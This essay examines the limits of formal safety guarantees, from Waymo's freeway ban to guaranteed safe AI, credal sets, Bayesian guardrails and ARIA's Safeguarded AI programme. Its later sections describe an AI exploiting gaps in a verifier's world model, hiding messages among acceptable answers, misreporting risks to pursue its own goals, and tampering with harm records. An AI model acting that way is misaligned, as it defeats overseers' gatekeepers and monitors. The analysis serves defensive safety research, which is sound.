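Waymo's driverless cars had no proved invariant, so their case involves a situation the system could not handle, not a broken proof. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety".

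Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, where workers and equipment could be present. In a separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV had already restricted the cars after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, but the problem continued.

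Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars continued to operate on city streets. The pause took freeways out of the operating domain until the company could show it had fixed the problem.

The cars may have failed to detect the closure, or detected it but misjudged which lanes were open. A proof of the kind described earlier would not necessarily have helped in either case. Standard assumptions about road users limit how fast they can move or brake, but do not cover what a row of cones or a line of slow police cars means. The closure would not have triggered a runtime monitor based on the same assumptions. A car can also drive through a closed work zone while keeping a safe distance from everything around it, which would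 satisfy a specification that only prohibits collisions.

Waymo's published analyses report substantially fewer injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers. That result and the DMV's finding can both be right, because an average over all miles reveals little about rare conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that work zones make up 0.1% of the miles and that the cars have ten times the human injury-crash rate there. If they have 80% fewer injury crashes than humans everywhere else, the overall reduction is still 79%. The average can therefore support the claim that the cars make travel safer without showing that they are safe around road workers.

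### What kind of assumption failed

The cases differ in how completely anyone could have listed the missing possibilities beforehand.

| Type of failure | What the design left out | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty interface (verified servers) | Duplicate messages, interrupted writes, limited memory | Correct and test the interface code |
| Non-compliant people (Überlingen) | A crew that manoeuvres against its advisory | Common rules, and logic that can reverse an advisory |
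| Wrong model of the surroundings (Waymo) | Closed lanes and police controlling traffic | Withdraw the cars from freeways |

Interface failures are the easiest to anticipate. UDP allows messages to be lost or duplicated, so a designer can include both cases in the disturbance set and prove the system correct for them. Memory limits are harder to reason about, but an engineer can measure them.

A game-theoretic analysis can account for every manoeuvre an intruding aircraft is physically able to make, but it cannot ensure that a crew follows the advisory it receives. Safety therefore also depends on how often crews comply, which regulators have to keep measuring.

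No comparable list exists for a public road. A developer can add cones, barriers and police traffic breaks to the model after they cause trouble, but this does not show what else the model lacks. Waymo's corrections after May did not prevent the incidents that led to the November ban, even though both involved construction zones.

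## Can such guarantees cover a general AI acting in the world?

Driverless cars perform a single task, yet their developers failed to foresee everything the cars would meet on public roads. A general AI may write software, order chemicals and advise patients, so a proof of its safety would have to cover far more transitions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of very capable systems should still have to provide a quantitative guarantee, because tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot rule it out. They note that users got around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

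### A model, a specification and a verifier

Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- The world model describes how actions change the world. For each state and action, it returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation.
- The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of a policy and a world model. The number could be the probability that nobody gets hurt.
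- The verifier calculates or bounds that number and produces evidence that other people can check.

A system qualifies if the number falls within an agreed range. The AI that proposes actions can remain a black box, because the verifier acts as a gatekeeper and checks its output.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Such a specification can restrict little beyond the system's own outputs.

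### Sets of models in place of one bound

Earlier guarantees used either a disturbance set, which assigns no probabilities, or a known probability distribution. A world model for a general AI would need to combine the two. Engineers may know a sensor's failure rate but have no basis for assigning a probability to a new kind of fraud. Economists call uncertainty without known probabilities *Knightian uncertainty*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it as uncertainty that no single precise distribution can represent, and uses *credal sets* as a simple way to express it. A credal set is a closed set of probability distributions that also contains every mixture of its members.

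*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) gives a small example. A robot tries twice to move to the next of three points, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The chance that it reaches the last point is therefore between 36% (0.6 × 0.6) and 81% (0.9 × 0.9). The robot passes a specification that requires a 30% chance of arrival but fails one that requires 50%, even though the true chance may well be above 50%.

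The same method works in the one-variable example, where the next state is 1.2x + u + w, |u| ≤ 0.6 and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1. Suppose w is the sum of a push and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The push can take any value from −0.4 to 0.4, can change at every step, and has no known probability distribution. The controller steers the state as close to zero as |u| ≤ 0.6 allows. The verifier assumes the worst push and then calculates the probability that the noise moves the state out of the safe set.

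| State x | Highest exit probability in one step, push up to 0.4 | The same if the push can reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in a billion | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.8 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 84% |

Both older methods are special cases of the credal-set approach. A credal set containing every distribution supported on [−W, W] gives the worst-case guarantee, and one containing a single distribution gives an ordinary probability.

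### When the true world lies outside the set

The last column of the table shows what happens if the engineer has left out the true distribution. At x = 0.8, the verifier certifies a risk of at most 0.8%, but the real risk is ten times as high. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the problem, because the calculation contains no error.

A general AI is especially likely to face a world outside its set when that world contains other capable agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain why in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H, and if Alice adopts one that does, Bob's assumption about her is false. In general, a learner's hypotheses can include the truth only if the learner can represent everything in its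 surroundings, which it cannot do when they contain agents as complex as itself.

Their remedy is to let each hypothesis describe the world only partly. In their model, a learner repeatedly chooses among options. For each option x, a hypothesis h gives a credal set h(x) of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary may pick any member of that set in each round. If h is true, the best average reward that anyone could guarantee is

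V = max over x of min over P in h(x) of the expected reward

The learner does not know which hypothesis is true. Its *regret* after T rounds is TV minus its expected total reward. For problems in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking options to average outcomes, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T. The average regret per round therefore falls to about a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. They also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

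Partial hypotheses make it easier to include the truth because they can leave another agent's behaviour unspecified, but at least one hypothesis must be consistent with the real world. Low regret is also a weaker guarantee than safety. The learner may make serious mistakes at first and compensate for them later, but it can't recover from a fatal one.

### Cautious Bayesian prediction

Another approach starts with many complete theories and uses data to choose among them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Suppose ten members are equally credible. Nine predict a 0.1% chance of harm from an action, and the tenth predicts 50%. The average is about 5%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action, which is a serious mistake if the tenth member is right.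 A guardrail that follows the most pessimistic member would reject it.

Listening to every pessimist, however implausible, would block almost everything, so the guardrail works as follows:

1. Rank the theories by their probability given the data so far.
2. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Reject the action if any remaining theory predicts a risk of harm above the limit.

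Let p be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never eliminated, however long the system runs. The highest risk predicted by any remaining theory is then an upper bound on the true risk. The proof uses a supermartingale, like the proofs of the bounds for random noise.

The experiment shows how this caution can reduce an agent's reward. An agent chose up to 25 times among ten options with unknown rewards, and the episode ended in an "explosion" if a reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were common. Intermediate values gave results similar to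 those of a guardrail that averaged the theories.

All of this requires the true theory to be on the list. If it is missing and the observations are independent, belief concentrates on the theories statistically closest to the truth. Those theories fit ordinary data best, but they may be badly wrong about a disaster that has never occurred.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, that the predictor itself may develop goals and misreport risks to achieve them. They propose training it only to explain a fixed set of data, never rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds any answer whose predicted odds of harm are too far above those of staying silent. They prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors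 at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small but do not measure them on a working system.

Their guarantee measures harm by the ideal Bayesian prediction from the available data, not by what happens in the world. They state that their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. An honest predictor can therefore satisfy the guarantee and still approve a dangerous action if nothing in its data reveals the danger.

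### Missing rules and missing data

Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that proofs apply to systems of symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021, but no proof covered the landing itself. Even with complete rules, a prover would need detailed data about the starting conditions. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body contains an estimated 36 trillion cells, and the effects of a new virus may take years to appear.

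Supporters reply that the model must be correct but need not be exact. A model may predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and a proof can use that limit without the exact temperature. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it might be enough to show that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the known laws of physics are extremely accurate in the conditions where present AI systems operate, so a proof could reliably use a model derived from those laws as a premise.

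This reply works well for some machines. Physical limits on acceleration were enough to prove that an aircraft can avoid an intruder, whatever the intruder's pilot intends. The reply works less well once the AI communicates with people. Suppose an AI proposes to email a plant engineer, and the specification forbids any action after which somebody might get hurt. A model based only on physics must allow for everything the engineer is physically able to do after reading the email, including sabotage. The verifier then has to reject every possible email, and also the option of sending none, since the engineer could sabotage the plant either way.

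A specification can avoid the second problem by limiting only the additional harm compared with doing nothing. Staying silent then meets the specification, but sending the emails still does not, because physics does not rule out an engineer who would commit sabotage only after reading the email. To approve any email, the designer has to assume that people will not react in certain ways, and the AI's own messages may make that psychological assumption false.

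Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a sufficiently accurate world model is possible if the most worrying scenarios are. Those scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well. But an AI trying to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can steer towards situations it understands, while a proof of safety has to cover every situation that an approved action could lead to. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that no human can audit.

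### Moving the problem into the model

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that after proving something relative to a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on identifying threats directly, and criticizes a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should formally verify that their products are safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

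Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, finds a similar gap in the world models that AI systems learn from data. Such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety argument needs to establish what happens to a particular car when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, and in what conditions it should stop driving. Zou notes that these assumptions, limits and causal links usually remain outside the learned model.

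Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and other outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage, as it was after the Überlingen collision, when investigators could identify the exact assumption that had failed. But an explicit assumption is no more likely to be true than a hidden one, and reviewers may not notice what the model leaves out.

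A second answer is to prove narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials, that AI hardware works only in a given area or for a limited time, and that DNA synthesisers cannot make certain pathogens. For example, a synthesiser could be restricted to sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof would then only have to show that the machine makes nothing outside the approved list, which requires no theory of human biology.

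The board still has to answer the biological question when it compiles the list, but it can take its time and refuse doubtful cases, whereas a general model would have to classify every sequence in advance. The guarantee is also narrower, because it does not cover a customer who joins two approved fragments in a laboratory, or a synthesiser without the lock. A collection of narrow guarantees could make several known routes to disaster much harder, but would not show that a general AI is safe.

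### Defining harm

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" must be incomplete. If so, an AI could satisfy the written specification and still do something people would consider harmful.

Dalrymple and colleagues also regard this as a serious problem. They warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work in normal situations but fail once an AI optimises for it. They suggest using several specifications at once, or cautious ones that forbid more than necessary. A cautious specification can be useful even if it does not fully define harm. For example, "the robot never leaves this room" excludes many kinds of harm.

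Young reaches a similar conclusion and proposes using physical mechanisms to enforce safety limits, whatever state the software is in. A fuse, for example, limits the current. Physical limits work best against harms that require energy, movement or access to equipment. They do little about harmful advice, which can fit into a few words.

### Short horizons, monitors and shutdown

If a world model is reliable only for a limited time, the guarantee can be limited to that time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, but safety still requires an invariant. In the one-variable example with disturbances of up to 0.51, a gatekeeper that checked only the next step could approve 13 actions in a row from x = 0, each with a valid proof. At the fourteenth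 decision, it could have no safe action left to approve, not even shutting down. A series of short guarantees is therefore enough only if each period provably ends in a state from which a fallback can keep the system safe.

Small risks also accumulate across renewals, just as small chances of model error accumulate across steps. In the experiment with exploding options, even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was 10% per action. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if every action carried that risk, about 93% of 25-action episodes would end in death. A gatekeeper needs to limit the total risk over the deployment, including the risk from other copies of the same AI, so the limit for each action may have to be extremely small. This makes it more likely that no useful action passes.

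Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the system for signs that its world model is wrong, and shutting it down or switching to a trustworthy backup if any appear. Some critics object that a real guarantee would make the monitor unnecessary.

The retort is correct about the word "guaranteed". The proof shows only that the system is safe if the model is correct, and the monitor is needed because the model may be wrong. The proof is still useful because engineers can derive the monitor's checks from it. For a general AI, irreversible harm is the harder problem. A monitor may detect that a person has reacted unexpectedly to a message, but only after the person has read it.

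### From gatekeepers to verified software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed these ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director and is now its technical adviser. Ammann, the current director, describes the original aim in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026. The aim was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

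In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had repeatedly exceeded his expectations and would probably acquire many of these skills anyway. Ammann reports that £18 million went instead to software tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

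ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications that control physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI had advanced so fast that the programme could no longer assume high-risk systems could be kept from open release. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build cybersecurity products. AI will verify these products and a separate team will attack them with AI tools, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The latest cut-off for proposals was 31 October 2026, so results will take some time.

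ARIA's stated reasons for changing its plan are the speed of AI progress and the state of politics. It does not cite a failed attempt to build a world model, so the change is weak evidence that such models are impossible. But the change postpones the hardest test, because in software people write most of the transition relation themselves. An earlier American programme, HACMS, produced verified components that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Success with a firewall would extend that record but would not show that anyone can model the people who use the network. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy grids, supply chains and medical devices, and wants a modelling language that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.

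### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialised work. They expected AI to take over much of that work, and it has begun to do so by producing difficult proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the AI that found such a proof, because a separate program checks it, and that program can be a few hundred lines long.

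This weakens objections about the difficulty of finding proofs. Young reports that even simplified forms of the problem of an AI verifying the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. Roughly, this means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, but a positive answer always has evidence that is quick to check. An AI can search for that evidence and a simple program can check it. The result still matters when even a powerful AI finds no proof, because the gatekeeper then has to refuse.

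Hatfield-Dodds's argument that the weights of large neural networks are far too complex for verification tools is also weaker against a gatekeeper, which requires a proof about each proposed action rather than an analysis of the weights. The AI can supply that proof.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make their premises true. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit. The programme therefore also funds tools for finding hidden assumptions, surprising consequences and counterexamples. AI provers could help by repeating a proof under many different premises. In the one-variable example, this would quickly show that the proof fails when disturbances can exceed 0.5. Engineers would then know which measurement matters most, but they would still have to make it.

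### An AI that searches for gaps in the model

A transition missing from the world model may be harmless if the system rarely triggers it by accident. Suppose one possible action in a million has a dangerous effect that the model leaves out. A controller that picked actions at random would trigger it about once in a million steps. But an AI that compares a million candidate plans will probably come across it on its first task, and will choose it if the hidden effect improves its score. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ on the chance that a model stays correct for n steps then gives little reassurance, because ε depends on what the AI is trying to do.

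The gatekeeper does not correct this bias. If the proofs are valid and the specification covers the harm in question, the gatekeeper blocks every plan that is dangerous according to the model, so the only dangerous plans left are those the model gets wrong. A more capable AI can search more plans, so a model that was good enough for one generation of AI may not be good enough for the next.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. They propose extending the proofs down to sensors, memory and processors. This would close the known gaps, but it would add assumptions about how the hardware behaves, and a capable AI could look for errors in those too.

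Developers can also give the AI less opportunity to search for gaps. One suggestion is to require a proof that only one solution meets the specification. The AI can then give that solution or decline, but it cannot hide a message or exploit a flaw by choosing among acceptable answers. This suits tasks with a single correct answer, such as some calculations, but not writing an email or planning a business. The predictor that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2026 would instead have no training incentive to look for gaps. Their guarantee does not cover agents that other developers build around the predictor, and Hatfield-Dodds argues that a simple loop can turn such a tool into an agent.

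An AI might also tamper with the record of harm. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one in which the data show whether harm has occurred and one in which they show only whether somebody has recorded it. As long as harm is recorded accurately, both theories predict the same data, so ordinary experience cannot distinguish them. A cautious guardrail keeps both, and can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts tampering as harmful. This protection works only if one of the guardrail's theories represents that way of tampering. Otherwise, every remaining theory may predict that the action is safe.
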